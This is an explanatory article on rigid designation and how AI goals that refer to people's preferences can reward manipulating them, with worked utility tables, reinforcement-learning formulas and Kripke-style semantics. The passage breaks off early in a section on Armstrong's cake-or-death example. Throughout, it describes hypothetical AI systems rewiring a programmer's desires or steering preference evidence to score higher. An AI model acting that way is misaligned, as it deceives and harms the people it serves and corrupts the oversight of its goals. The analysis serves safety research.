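# Rigid designation and the incentive for an AI to manipulate the people it learns from

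## Why a goal that refers to people's preferences can reward changing them

In the philosophy of language, a rigid designator is an expression that picks out the same thing in every possible situation in which that thing exists. A person's name is the standard example. "The tallest person here" is not rigid, because it would have picked out someone else if a taller person had walked in. The concept is used in AI safety to address a problem with goals that refer to people's preferences. A system with the goal of satisfying those preferences can succeed by changing the world to fit them or by changing the preferences themselves, and the second may be easier.

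### "Do what I want"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, described this difficulty briefly in his 2008 essay *Morality as Fixed Computation*. A programmer builds an AI on the principle "Do what I want". Yudkowsky sets aside the fact that nobody can build a goal system out of an English sentence, and he assumes the programmer is lucky enough that the AI does not tile the universe with paperclips. The AI has a utility function, which assigns a numerical value to each state of the world, and it acts to maximize the expected value. Yudkowsky lists four of these values.

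| What the programmer desires | What exists | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| X, weakly | 20 units of X | +20 |
| Y, strongly | 20 units of X | 0 |
| X, weakly | 30 units of Y | 0 |
| Y, strongly | 30 units of Y | +60 |

Each line looks sensible on its own. Things the programmer does not want have no value, and a strong desire counts for more than a weak one. But the programmer's desires are part of the state of the world, just as the stock of X is, so the AI can change either. If X is hard to obtain, the AI does best to make the programmer strongly desire Y and then produce a great deal of Y. Yudkowsky suggests iron atoms for Y because they are very stable.

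Some arithmetic that is not in the essay illustrates how strong the incentive is. Suppose the AI has a chance *p* of producing 20 units of X, and a chance *q* of rewiring the programmer and making 30 units of Y, and that failure is worth nothing. Serving the programmer as he is has an expected utility of 20*p*. Rewiring him has an expected utility of 60*q*, which is larger whenever *q* exceeds a third of *p*. So even an AI that was certain of delivering X would rewire the programmer if it had more than a one in three chance of succeeding. It could do this without malice and without being wrong about anything, including what the programmer wants.

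The numbers are invented, but researchers have since found the same structure in more ordinary settings. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) recounts how they formalised it first for recommender systems, which can gain by shifting users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy, and then for reinforcement learning in general, where a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. Researchers have been slower to agree on a remedy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) noted that few had tried to say what a system should optimise when preferences change.

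### Why obstructing the AI is not enough

Bounding the utility function, or making the AI indifferent to how much the programmer wants things, takes away the reward for strong desires but can still leave an incentive to rewire the programmer. If any satisfied desire scores 1, the AI compares only *p* and *q*, and rewiring still has the higher expected score whenever the AI is more likely to obtain iron than X. Yudkowsky also answers that an AI that maximises expected utility still has a motive to make the programmer want something it can obtain with near certainty.

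A designer might instead forbid the AI to modify the programmer. Yudkowsky replies that the AI then cannot talk to the programmer, because talking to people modifies them. Nobody seems to have answered this objection. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, points out that even plain, true information can change what a person wants. The designer needs a way to permit counsel while forbidding manipulation, but Byrnes reviews the existing definitions and finds none that works for the kind of AI he studies. He thinks this is partly because people call an influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't. The designer could ask for an AI with no stake in what its listeners end up believing, but Byrnes doubts that such an AI could explain anything new and difficult, since a good explainer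 notices that the listener is confused and tries again.

That leaves the option of banning particular methods, such as drugs or lies. Yudkowsky expects a very intelligent AI to search for loopholes and change the programmer's desires indirectly. In Byrnes's example of a possible indirect route, an AI wants a world of maximal pleasure but also wants to respect social norms. It breaks no norm, but over time the norms drift toward the world it wants. More recent proposals limit the amount and kind of influence, rather than banning a list of acts as Yudkowsky imagined. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), for example, uses people's "meta-preferences" to restrict which courses of action the system may consider, including how far it may shift someone's preferences or beliefs. That is a better constraint than a list, but it still depends on somebody measuring the shift correctly, and the system would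 score higher if the measurement missed something.

Yudkowsky concludes that, as a general rule, nobody can patch such a flawed design. His argument doesn't quite establish this, since he examines only a handful of patches and another might work. It does show what is wrong with the ones he examines, which all still reward the AI for reaching the outcome in the bottom row of the table and then try to stop it from getting there.

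### The two calculators

Yudkowsky attributes the problem to how the AI judges futures. He says people do not consider a future good merely because the people in it have what they want. If they did, they would be glad to have someone alter their brains to crave something easy to get.

A reader who commented beneath *Morality as Fixed Computation* objected that people do change their wants to make them easier to satisfy, as when they take up an ascetic philosophy and learn to want less. The reader also asked who would refuse a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. Another reader answered that ascetics change only their instrumental values, the things they want for the sake of something else, and keep their terminal values, the things they want for themselves. That reply may be too neat, because it is hard to check which values a convert has changed. But the examples are a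 weaker objection than they seem. The would-be ascetic chooses the simple life because he finds it better according to the wants he has now, rather than because he would accept any want he could satisfy.

Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with two calculators. Someone presses "2", "+" and "3" on each. An ordinary calculator calculates 2 + 3 and can get it wrong. The other calculates what it will itself display when someone presses those keys, so whatever it displays is correct, even 7. An AI with the goal "Do what I want" resembles this second calculator, since it can act on the programmer to make them want almost any outcome. People resemble the ordinary calculator, because they ask questions such as how to keep their friends from harm or how everyone could have more fun, and deciding on an answer does not make it right.

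Yudkowsky supposes that the ordinary calculator wants to build an AI to answer its question but cannot read its own transistors. The question is long, has no simple approximation, and cannot be printed out, so the AI has to examine the calculator to find the question before answering it. Rewarding the AI whenever its answer matches the calculator's question would recreate the self-referring calculator, because the AI could then change the question. The designer has to let the AI use the programmer as evidence about the question without letting the programmer's future state define it.

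Yudkowsky's "fixed" question still allows people to learn. He says moral arguments can change people's terminal values, and even their view of what counts as a moral argument, but all of these changes develop from a particular starting point. He doesn't explain how to build an AI this way, and says he was still working on parts of the problem. One reader suggested something close to a method: since the utility depends on both the programmer's desire and the quantity of X, the AI could hold the desire constant and respond only to changes in the quantity. Philosophers of language already had a good account of what it takes to hold something constant while everything around it varies.

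### Rigid designators

Saul Kripke, the American philosopher who coined the term "rigid designator", liked to illustrate it with the planet Venus, an example explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators*. "Hesperus" is an old name for a bright body that people saw in the evening, which is Venus. Venus is the brightest thing in the evening sky apart from the moon, so the sentence "Hesperus is the brightest non-lunar object in the evening sky" is true, but it might have been false. If a cloud of cosmic dust had dimmed Venus, Mars might have been the brightest object instead. When we describe that situation, "Hesperus" still refers to Venus, so it is a rigid designator, while "the brightest non-lunar object in the evening sky" refers to Mars, so it is not.

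Philosophers describe this in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been, including the way things actually are. One can use the phrase without believing that other universes exist.

Rigidity concerns what *our* expression picks out when we describe other possible situations, which is often confused with how the people in those situations talk. In a world where everyone calls Mars "Hesperus", our word "Hesperus" still refers to Venus, and we can truly say that the people there use the name for something other than Hesperus. Likewise, if the AI rewires the programmer so that he sincerely says "I want iron", a goal that refers rigidly to his earlier desires still refers to them. Rigidity also does not give a word a natural bond with its object that would make every listener or machine understand it. A designer can write a rigid goal and still have a system that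 takes it to be about something else.

Some descriptions are also rigid. "The successor of 2" picks out 3 in every possible world, since the facts of arithmetic do not vary. The distinction between rigid and non-rigid descriptions fits Yudkowsky's calculators. "The sum of 2 and 3" is rigid, so it refers to 5 whatever the calculator does. "What this calculator displays" is non-rigid, because its referent depends on the calculator's behaviour.

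A name can also refer rigidly to something that its users know little about. Early astronomers called a body they saw in the evening "Hesperus" and a body they saw in the morning "Phosphorus", without knowing that the two were the same. On Kripke's view, both names referred to Venus all along, so "Hesperus is Phosphorus" could not have been false, although people had to discover by observation that it was true. Similarly, a goal can have a definite referent before anyone, including the system, knows what that referent is like, which helps a designer who cannot spell it out.

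Kripke argued that a description can fix the reference of a term without giving its meaning, so a speaker can attach a rigid term to something he cannot fully describe. For example, someone once decreed that "one metre" was to be the length of a certain stick at a certain time. If the stick had been heated then, it would have been longer than one metre, because "one metre" names the length the stick actually had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another example, in which a speaker introduces the name "Joy" for whoever is the most joyful individual. "Joy" then refers to that individual even when we talk about possible worlds where he or she is glum. A designer could likewise use the description "the preferences that these people actually have" to pick out certain preferences. The goal would then concern those preferences, even if the description no longer fit them.

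Simply decreeing a reference may not be enough to fix it. When parents name a baby, something has to settle that the name belongs to the person and not to the body. Critics in the tradition of John Locke say that a speaker with no criteria in mind has not settled this. Kripke thinks that speakers can manage without such criteria, and in everyday talk they plainly do. A designer is in a weaker position, because a programmer has passing urges, habits and things he says to be polite as well as considered preferences, and a system that has to act on his "preferences" will treat something as the referent. Rigidity keeps the referent constant once there is one, but doesn't help the designer choose it.

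Kripke also left open what a rigid designator refers to in a situation where its object does not exist, which matters more for goals than for the names of planets. On one account it refers to nothing. On another, for which the philosopher Nathan Salmon coined the phrase "obstinate rigidity", it refers to the object anyway, just as we are still talking about Hitler when we say that he might never have been born. If an AI erases the programmer's desire for X, that desire no longer exists. A goal that lapsed as a result would be of little use, so the designer needs an obstinately rigid designator. Alternatively, the designer can take the referent to be the content of the desire, a ranking of possible outcomes, which still exists after the programmer changes his mind.

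A term's reference can be compared across times as well as across possible worlds. A passing comet may outshine Venus next month, and "the brightest non-lunar object in the evening sky" will then refer to the comet, while "Hesperus" will still refer to Venus. Philosophers call constancy across possible worlds modal rigidity, and constancy across times temporal rigidity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates how the word "now" can keep a description's reference constant over time, using the example of Petrarch, the humanist most closely associated with the Italian Renaissance, who wrote the epic *Africa*. It may not always be true that the humanist most closely associated with the Renaissance wrote *Africa*, since Lorenzo Valla could one day become more famous than Petrarch. But it will always be true that the humanist *now* most closely associated with it did.

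An expression can be rigid across times without being rigid across possible worlds, and vice versa. "What the programmer wants at noon on the first day" fixes the time, but it picks out different wants in a world where he had a different upbringing. "What the programmer wants in the actual world" always refers to the real programmer's wants, but if the time is left open, those wants can change. If the AI really does rewire him, his new wants are wants he has in the actual world. The word "actual" therefore doesn't protect him by itself, and a designer has to specify which preferences it covers.

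### The same problem in the terms of reinforcement learning

To check whether a goal rewards influence, one needs a more exact description of a system that acts and learns. A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, given what it has seen. An *environment* is a full account of how the world answers each action. The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it starts with a *prior*, a set of initial probabilities over the candidates. A *reward function* gives a number to each history, that is, to each sequence of actions and observations. If $\pi$ is a policy, $\mu$ an environment, $h$ a history and $R$ the reward function, the expected reward of the policy is

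$$V(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}P(\mu)\sum_{h}P(h\mid\mu,\pi)\,R(h)$$

and the best policy is the one that makes this sum largest. Yudkowsky's AI fits the scheme, with utility in the place of reward. Write $u(\theta,x)$ for how well an outcome $x$ satisfies the preferences $\theta$, and let $\theta_0$ be the programmer's preferences before the AI acts and $\theta_T$ his preferences at the end. The table belongs to an AI whose reward is $u(\theta_T,x)$. The AI's actions affect both of the things inside the brackets. With $u(\theta_0,x)$ as the reward, they affect only the outcome.

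In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), a human's policy covers what the human would do in every situation, including when someone manipulates or coerces them. The paper models manipulation by adding a yes-or-no flag to each state. The human follows their usual policy unless the flag is on, in which case they follow a policy that is best for some other reward function, perhaps because of propaganda, drugs or, in the extreme case, brain surgery. On one assessment, the human's true reward function is the same whether the flag is on or off, and the agent has overridden it where the flag is on. An observer who saw only the flagged behaviour would see a person who seemed to want something else. Calling this "overriding" therefore requires referring to a reward function that the person's present behaviour no longer expresses.

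In a causal diagram, each node stands for a variable, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second, and a path is a chain of arrows. In the diagram for Yudkowsky's AI, one path runs from the AI's action to the stock of X and Y, and then to the AI's utility. Another runs from the action to the programmer's later desires, and then to the utility. This second path gives the AI an incentive to rewire the programmer. If the utility depends on $\theta_0$ instead, the arrow from the later desires to the utility disappears. The arrow from the action to those desires remains, because the AI can still affect the programmer, but it can no longer raise its utility simply by giving him desires that are easier to satisfy.

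Researchers use diagrams of this kind to look for incentives. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) informally defines a system as having an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour raises the reward the system receives during training. The paper warns that reading the objective function is often not enough to find the incentives, because they depend on the whole training set-up. It also warns that an agent may never act on an incentive, for instance because it has not discovered that it could.

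An AI that has nothing to gain from changing the programmer's desires may still change them as a side effect of something else. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) separates states that an agent can easily harm on purpose from states that it can easily harm by accident. In the paper's example, a program that makes the user type "Delete my_repo" before it deletes anything prevents accidents but does not stop an intruder, who can type the same words. A secret password guards against both. Changing what the AI's goal refers to guards against deliberate influence, but not against side effects.

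### The proposal

The proposal being tested is to give an AI a goal that rigidly designates the preferences people actually have, so that changing people does not change what counts as achieving the goal.

If "actually have" in Yudkowsky's table means the weak desire for X that the AI finds at the start, only two of the four numbers change. The outcome where the programmer has been rewired to crave Y (iron) but has 20 units of X rises from 0 to +20. The outcome where he has been rewired and has plenty of iron falls from +60 to 0. Rewiring him to want iron and then making it is now worth nothing, while trying to get him some X is worth 20*p*. Unlike the patches that Yudkowsky rejects, this reading removes the reward for rewiring him, and it does so without forbidding the AI to talk to anyone.

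In the table, though, the AI already knows about the weak desire for X. A real system would have to learn about it from what the programmer says and does, and the AI can influence that evidence too. A rigid goal would be a poor safeguard if the AI could influence its own conclusions about what the goal refers to.

The proposal is also worded as though a designer could write a goal directly into an AI. Developers train today's most capable systems on examples and feedback, and these systems acquire any goals they have during that training. Suppose a system earns reward in training for doing what people want, and those people's preferences don't change during training. The phrase "what these people want" could describe whatever they want at any given time, or it could name the preferences they have now. Both readings recommend the same actions and earn the same reward, so the system could acquire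 a goal with either meaning, and a good record in training is no evidence that its goal refers rigidly to people's current preferences.

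## Spelling out whose preferences are meant, at what time and in which world

Writing the goal out more fully, as "Do what I actually want now", doesn't fully remove that ambiguity, because what "I", "actually" and "now" refer to depends on the situation in which someone uses them. The goal is incomplete until something specifies the person, the world and the time.

The philosopher David Kaplan's influential theory of such words separates two parts of their meaning. The *content* is what a word contributes on one occasion, and the *character* is the rule that determines the content on each occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* illustrates the theory with "I", whose rule is that it refers to whoever is speaking. When Barack Obama used "I" in his inaugural address, it referred rigidly to Obama, even in a remark about how he might have lost. If John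 McCain had won and given the address, "I" would have referred just as rigidly to McCain. Kaplan represents an occasion of use as a world, a person in that world, and a time at which the person exists. The designer has to supply the same three items.

A rigid goal can still give an AI an incentive to change people. The word "I" refers rigidly each time it is used, but its referent depends on who is speaking. If a goal's referent also depends on context, and the AI's actions influence that context, then they influence what the goal refers to.

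### Which people

Yudkowsky's example has one programmer, so everyone knows who "I" is. Once thousands of people use a system, the designer has to replace "I" with something else, and the obvious replacements are not rigid. "The user" refers to whoever is at the keyboard. Even "you" may not be rigid. On one account discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a host who says "you" to a visitor means something like "the person at the door", which would have referred to someone else if someone else had come. But Kaplan thinks "you" refers directly to the individual.

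If a goal does not fix which people it refers to, a system can gain by changing the group to one that is easier to please. Suppose a system has three users, whose satisfaction is 9, 9 and 3, and its goal is to maximize the average satisfaction of its users, which is now 7. If it annoys the third user until he leaves, the average rises to 9, although nobody's preferences have changed. A goal that names the three people removes this incentive but ignores anyone who arrives later. A goal that refers to "everyone who will actually be using the system next year" includes newcomers but restores the incentive, because the system affects who will be there.

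Moral philosophers have to fill the same gap in response-dependent accounts, which define a property such as redness or wrongness by the responses it produces. Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, gives the general form: a thing has the property if any being of sort B, presented with it under conditions C, would respond in manner R. Vallentyne says that a fully developed account would specify both the beings and the conditions. The phrase "people's actual preferences" specifies the beings only vaguely, as "people", and leaves out the conditions. The conditions matter because the same person may prefer different things when tired, when rested, or after an hour of talking to the AI.

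### Three readings of what the programmer wants

Suppose the designer has settled on one programmer, so that only the time and the world remain open. The word "now" does not fix the time by itself. If the AI stores the sentence and consults it again every morning, "now" may refer each time to that morning, and an AI that rewired the programmer on Monday would serve his new wants on Tuesday. The designer needs to write a date, and the date should come before the AI has had any influence on him. (Whether the date should ever move forward as he changes his mind is a separate problem.)

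Yudkowsky's AI has four options. It can leave the programmer alone, so that he still weakly desires X, or modify him so that he strongly desires Y. In either case, it can make 20 units of X or 30 units of Y. We assume for simplicity that it succeeds at whatever it tries. Yudkowsky's four numbers give a value to each combination of desire and product, so we can use them to score each option under three readings of "what he wants". The scoring and the argument built on it below are this reference's own.

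| What the AI does | His later preferences | His present preferences | The preferences he will actually have later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves him alone, makes 20 X | 20 | 20 | 20 or 0 |
| Leaves him alone, makes 30 Y | 0 | 0 | 0 or 60 |
| Modifies him, makes 20 X | 0 | 20 | 20 or 0 |
| Modifies him, makes 30 Y | 60 | 0 | 0 or 60 |

Under "his later preferences", the AI judges each outcome by the preferences he has in that outcome, as Yudkowsky's original AI does. Under "his present preferences", it judges every outcome by his present weak desire for X, so iron (Y) is worth nothing.

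Under the last reading, every outcome is evaluated by the preferences he has in the future that actually happens. The cells hold two numbers because that future is not yet settled. The first number applies if the AI actually leaves him alone, and the second if it actually modifies him.

A designer could easily choose this last reading by mistake, because the word "actually" seems to tie the goal to the real person and the reading allows for people to change. But the actual future includes whatever the AI does to him. Whether the reading rewards manipulation depends on what "actually" means in a sentence about several possible futures.

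### How "actually" works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "It is possible for everything that is actually red to be shiny". This means that in some possible world, all the things that are red in our world are shiny together, not all the things that are red in that world. A logic that evaluates a sentence at one world at a time cannot express this, because the sentence concerns two worlds at once. Logicians therefore single out one world as the actual one and add an operator, "actually", that evaluates what follows it at that world, however many other possible worlds the sentence has introduced. This semantics is called two-dimensional because it gives a sentence a truth value relative to a pair of worlds. *Actuality and The A Priori* recounts that logicians developed it for "now" and "then" in the logic of time as well as for "actually" in the logic of possibility.

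If Obama won the 2008 election in the designated world, the operator makes "Obama actually won the 2008 election" true at every possible world, and so a necessary truth. This is awkward, because the election could have gone the other way. The logicians John Crossley and Lloyd Humberstone dealt with this by adding another operator, "fixedly", which varies the world designated as actual. A sentence is "fixedly actually" true if it is true no matter which world is designated. The sentence about Obama fails that test because it is false when the designated world is one where McCain won.

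In a 1980 paper, Martin Davies and Humberstone used these tools to separate two kinds of necessity, which they called superficial and deep, following the philosopher Gareth Evans. A sentence is superficially necessary if, once one world is designated as actual, it is true at every world. It is deeply necessary if it is true whichever world is actual. The two can differ for sentences containing a name such as "Julius", which Evans introduced for whoever invented the zip. Davies and Humberstone consider treating the name as short for "the actual inventor of the zip". "Julius" then refers rigidly to one person, but which person depends on how the actual world turned out.

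Philosophers describe the same contrast as two ways of considering a possible situation. The philosopher Frank Jackson explains it with the word "water" and Twin Earth, an imaginary planet whose lakes hold a clear, drinkable liquid with a different chemical make-up, XYZ. To consider Twin Earth *as counterfactual* is to assume that our own lakes hold H2O and ask what would have been the case had they held XYZ. They would not have held water, because "water" refers to H2O. To consider Twin Earth *as actual* is to suppose that our lakes have always held XYZ, in which case "water" refers to XYZ.

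These two ways of thinking are easy to confuse. *actual ambiguities* (2005) considers a man in another possible world who says that he is actually cold. If "actually" refers to his own world, he is right as long as he is cold there, but if it refers to ours, being cold in his world does not make the remark true. The post uses this distinction to explain what is wrong with an argument that nobody can believe a contingent truth, meaning one that could have been false. The argument is that believing something is the same as believing that it is *actually* so, and that whatever is actually so is necessarily so. The first premise holds only if "actually" refers to the believer's own world, whichever that is, and the second only if it refers to our world in particular.

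A designer could make a parallel mistake by arguing that nothing the AI does can affect what the programmer will want. The argument is that he will want whatever he will actually want, and that what he will actually want is the same in every possible world because "actually" makes the phrase rigid. The conclusion is absurd, but the reasoning is similar to thinking that a goal is safe from manipulation because it contains the word "actual".

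Kaplan also devised an operator, "dthat", which turns a description into a term for whatever the description picks out on the occasion of use. The description then plays no further part in the content. In "the preferences he actually has", however, the description remains, and one has to apply it to the designated world. Martí and Martínez-Fernández (2019) note that philosophers had observed differences between "dthat" and "actually" without examining them in depth, and set out to find which differences affect whether a sentence is true.

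A designer can have the AI store either the man's ranking of outcomes or a query such as "what did he want at noon on the first day?" An AI that stores the ranking no longer depends on the man, but it has no way to correct the ranking if it copied it wrongly. An AI that stores the query can correct its mistakes, provided that it still has reliable evidence about what he wanted then. Neither method works for a goal that refers to his later preferences, because there is no ranking to store yet and the AI's own actions will help determine the answer to the query.

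### The actual future, worked through

The third reading can now be written as a function of two options. Let $a$ be the option whose score is wanted, and let $a^*$ be the option that the AI actually takes. Write $\theta_T(a^*)$ for the preferences the programmer ends up with if the AI takes $a^*$, and $x(a)$ for what the AI makes under $a$. With $u$ as before for how well an outcome satisfies a set of preferences, the score is

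$$U(a,a^*)=u(\theta_T(a^*),\,x(a))$$

Each row of the table below is for the case where one option is the actual one, and the columns give the scores all four options then receive.

| Option considered as actual | Leave him, make X | Leave him, make Y | Modify him, make X | Modify him, make Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave him, make X | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Leave him, make Y | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Modify him, make X | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
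| Modify him, make Y | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Suppose first that the AI considers each option as actual. If it supposes that it will leave the programmer alone and make X, it finds that he will want X and scores the option 20. If it supposes that it will modify him and make iron, it finds that he will crave iron and scores the option 60. The scores for the four options are on the diagonal from top left to bottom right: 20, 0, 0, 60. Manipulation beats leaving him alone by 60 to 20, as it did when the goal referred to "his later preferences" without the word "actually".

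An ordinary reward-maximiser makes this comparison. In the formula for expected reward, $R(h)$ scores each history by what happens in it, with no second argument for an actual history to judge it by. If a designer defines $R$ by the preferences the programmer actually has at the end, the program will score each history by the preferences the programmer has at the end of that history, and so compute the diagonal. To get anything else, the designer has to build the second argument into the goal.

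Suppose instead that the AI predicts what it will do, works out what the programmer will want as a result, and holds that answer constant while it compares its options. It now compares scores along a single row. In every row, the score depends only on whether the AI makes X or Y, so modifying the programmer doesn't change it. If the AI predicts that it will leave him alone, making X scores 20 whether or not it modifies him. If it predicts that it will modify him, making iron scores 60 either way.

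Modifying the programmer therefore doesn't raise the AI's score, but so far it doesn't lower it either, so the AI could settle on doing it. If the AI expects to modify him and make iron, that plan scores 60 and no other plan scores more. Likewise, no plan scores more than leaving him alone and making X if that is what the AI expects to do.

A small cost breaks the tie. Let modifying him cost 1 unit, for the effort involved, and check each option by supposing that the AI has chosen it:

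| The AI's choice | What he will want | Scores, in the order of the columns above | Is the choice still best? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave him, make X | X | 20, 0, 19, −1 | Yes |
| Leave him, make Y | X | 20, 0, 19, −1 | No, leaving him and making X is better |
| Modify him, make X | Y | 0, 60, −1, 59 | No, leaving him and making Y is better |
| Modify him, make Y | Y | 0, 60, −1, 59 | No, leaving him and making Y is better |

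Only leaving him alone and making X is still best once the AI has chosen it. Decision theorists call such a choice ratifiable. The result holds if modifying him lowers the AI's utility by any positive amount, not just 1. Leaving him alone then beats modifying him by that amount in every row, so the AI cannot consistently expect to modify him. It has to expect that he will go on wanting X, so its best option is to make X. An AI that starts with the wrong prediction and keeps revising it reaches the same choice. If it expects to modify him and make iron, its best option is to leave him alone and make iron. But if it is going to leave him alone, he will want X, so it should make X.

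This result is better than the word "actually" seemed likely to produce, but it is fragile because it depends on the AI revising its prediction until the prediction matches what it does. Suppose the AI stops deliberating while it still thinks there is a probability $r$ that it will modify the programmer. Leaving him alone and making X has an expected score of $20(1-r)$, while leaving him alone and making iron has an expected score of $60r$, which is greater whenever $r$ is above a quarter. The AI then makes iron without manipulating the programmer, who still wants X and has no use for the iron.

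The result also reverses if modifying the programmer brings a small advantage. Suppose he would ask fewer questions if he craved iron, saving the AI 1 unit of effort. If the AI expects to leave him alone, the scores become 20, 0, 21 and 1, and modifying him is better. If it expects to modify him, they become 0, 60, 1 and 61, and modifying him and making iron is the only choice that is still best once chosen. A goal that refers to his present preferences would also lead the AI to modify him, for a score of 21 rather than 20, but it would still make X, which is what he wanted before it interfered.

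Davies and Humberstone's distinction explains why the readings behave differently. "The preferences he will actually have" refers to the same preferences throughout any one row, which is superficial necessity, but to different preferences in different rows, and the AI's choice decides which row it is in. "The preferences he had at noon on the first day" can also vary between rows if the AI is unsure what he wanted at noon, but nothing the AI does after noon affects which of those rows is the real one. A designer can therefore leave the referent unknown, provided it depends only on things outside the AI's influence.

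The date does more than the word "actually" to fix which preferences the goal refers to. If the designer names a time before the AI's options diverge, all the options share the same past up to then, and the goal has the same referent with or without the word. If the time comes later, what the programmer wants may differ between options, and "actually" helps only if the AI holds its prediction of those preferences constant across them. A designer who wants to name a later time but exclude the AI's influence could refer to the preferences the programmer would have had without the system, but this raises other difficulties.

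### Acts that are best only if nobody does them

If modifying the programmer carries a penalty, the actual-future reading has the strange implication that leaving him alone and making iron is the best option only when the AI does something else. If the AI modifies him, the best thing it could have done was to leave him alone and make iron. But if it had done that, the best thing would have been to leave him alone and make X.

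Moral philosophers have discussed this kind of oddity as a violation of normative invariance, the principle that whether an act is right or wrong does not depend on whether anyone performs it. Theories that tie rightness to people's preferences can violate the principle if performing the act changes those preferences. Suppose moving abroad would make someone glad to have moved, and staying would make her glad to have stayed. If she ought to do whatever her later self will actually favour, each course is right if she takes it and wrong if she doesn't.

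Bykvist (2007) argues in *Violations of Normative Invariance* that this dependence seems paradoxical but is not paradoxical in itself, though many would treat it as a refutation of the theory. If he is right, a designer cannot dismiss the actual-future reading as incoherent. The working above partly supports him, because the reading gives every option a definite score once the AI has chosen. The problem is practical, since an AI consults its goal in order to choose, and this goal ranks the options only after the AI has formed some expectation about its choice. A goal that refers to present preferences ranks the options the same way whatever the AI expects to do.

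### Values that depend on the people who hold them

Philosophers faced much the same problem when they tried to define value. Lewis (1989), in *Dispositional theories of value*, defended a theory on which values depend on human psychology. Roughly, something is a value exactly when it belongs to the right category and ideal conditions would dispose us to value it. Lewis says this leaves five questions open: what attitude "valuing" is, what category of things is appropriate, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and what modal status the definition has (whether, and in what sense, it holds necessarily). A designer who writes "people's preferences" into a goal has to answer very similar questions, such as whether the relevant conditions are those of a calm afternoon or a sales call.

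The question of modal status is the one that bears on manipulation. If values are whatever we are disposed to value, then a drug that disposed everyone to value iron filings would turn iron filings into a value. Most people find this hard to believe and think the drug would make everyone value something worthless. The obvious repair is to rigidify the definition, so that a value is whatever we are *actually* disposed to value. We then judge the imagined world with the drug by the dispositions we have in this one, and iron filings are worthless in both.

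Lewis denies that his theory makes different things valuable in a world where we had different dispositions, but he writes that "it comes too close for comfort." Two-dimensional semantics shows how a rigidified theory can come so close. People in the world with the drug value the wrong things if we consider that world as counterfactual. But if we consider it as actual, iron filings are valuable, because people's dispositions have changed while the rule that connects "value" to them has not. People in that world who rigidified their definition would be as confident as we are, and would think we were wrong to value anything else.

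For Lewis, this is an uncomfortable feature of a theory about what might have been. It gives nobody a motive to act, because nobody can choose whether humans evolved to love iron. But an AI that can administer the drug can choose between worlds considered as actual. If its goal refers to whatever people will actually be disposed to value, it may have a good reason to choose the world with the drug.

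Smith (1989), in a companion paper to Lewis's with the same title, looks for a referent that does not depend on what people happen to be like. He also defines rightness by a disposition to desire, but for him an act is right if the agent would desire to do it after deliberating by valid principles of reason. His example of such a principle is that if a person can relieve someone's pain by acting in some way, then acting in that way is desirable, other things being equal. Any rational creature who reasoned by these principles would have the resulting desires, so drugging the population would not change what is right.

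A goal defined in Smith's way would be very hard to manipulate, but it might refer to nothing. Smith accepts that if no such principles are valid, every judgement that an act is right is, strictly speaking, false. He suggests that we might then revise our concept of rightness, perhaps to a relative one that doesn't appeal to reason. That would bring back the dependence on particular people that the theory had avoided. An AI with Smith's goal also might not be satisfying people's preferences at all, since it would act on the preferences they would have if they reasoned perfectly, which may be rather different from the ones they have.

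### Is Yudkowsky's "right" a rigid designator?

Yudkowsky's readers had a similar argument about his view of ethics, which he developed in *Morality as Fixed Computation* and the essays around it. A philosopher among them proposed that Yudkowsky uses "right" as a rigid designator. On this reading, "right" means roughly "promotes X, Y and Z", where X, Y and Z are things such as love and friendship. The word has that meaning because a suitably idealised version of the speaker values those things. The speaker's values fix what the word refers to, but the word is not about those values, much as the evening sky helped to fix the reference of "Hesperus".

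Murder would therefore still be wrong if the speaker acquired the desires of a serial killer. He would then speak a slightly different language, and his sentence "Murder is right" would be true in that language without contradicting what he says today. According to the philosopher, one merit of this view is that it does not recommend inducing desires in order to satisfy them.

Yudkowsky did not accept the label, though the disagreement was mostly verbal. He seems to have taken the label to mean that a word inherently refers to one thing, whoever uses it. He pointed out that someone who hears "numbers" and thinks of Euclidean geometry has only connected the sound with a different subject, and has not said anything false. Other readers correctly replied that a word can be rigid even if other speakers use the same sound for something else. When the philosopher restated the view accordingly,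 Yudkowsky said it sounded good, although he wanted a way to put it without talking about reference.

People disagreed more seriously about whether the view is correct. The philosopher who had proposed the interpretation thought it was a poor theory of ethics. Suppose two people disagree about abortion and no argument or information would bring them to agree. If each person's values fix what "right" refers to when that person says it, they are talking about different things and do not really disagree, which seems wrong. The view also seems to imply that people can know without investigation that their own deepest values are right, since those values determine what the word means. A defender replied that people know their own values imperfectly, so they can still be mistaken about what is right. Another reader suspected that making moral words rigid is a kind of trick that keeps them sounding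 absolute when, under this theory, they no longer are.

These objections matter less to someone who only wants to stop an AI from manipulating people's values, since a goal can do that without being a correct theory of ethics. But disagreement is also a practical problem. When a company gives a system the goal "do what is right" or "do what we want", the people writing the goal have different values, and so do the people who will use the system. If each person's values fix a separate referent, rigidity keeps each referent constant, but the designer still has to specify which one the AI should serve or how it should combine them.

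## Testing whether the system can steer what it learns

Once a designer has specified the people, the time and the world, the system still has to find out what those people want, using evidence it can influence. The designer therefore needs to test whether the system can push its conclusions towards preferences that are easy to satisfy.

### Cake or death

Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) illustrates the danger with an agent that is unsure whether it ought to bake cakes or kill people. It gives each view a probability of one half, and it can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. A cake counts as 1 if baking is right, and each death counts as 1 if killing is right. Before acting, the agent can ask its programmer, whose answer it will accept completely, and it has already worked out that the programmer will say "cake".

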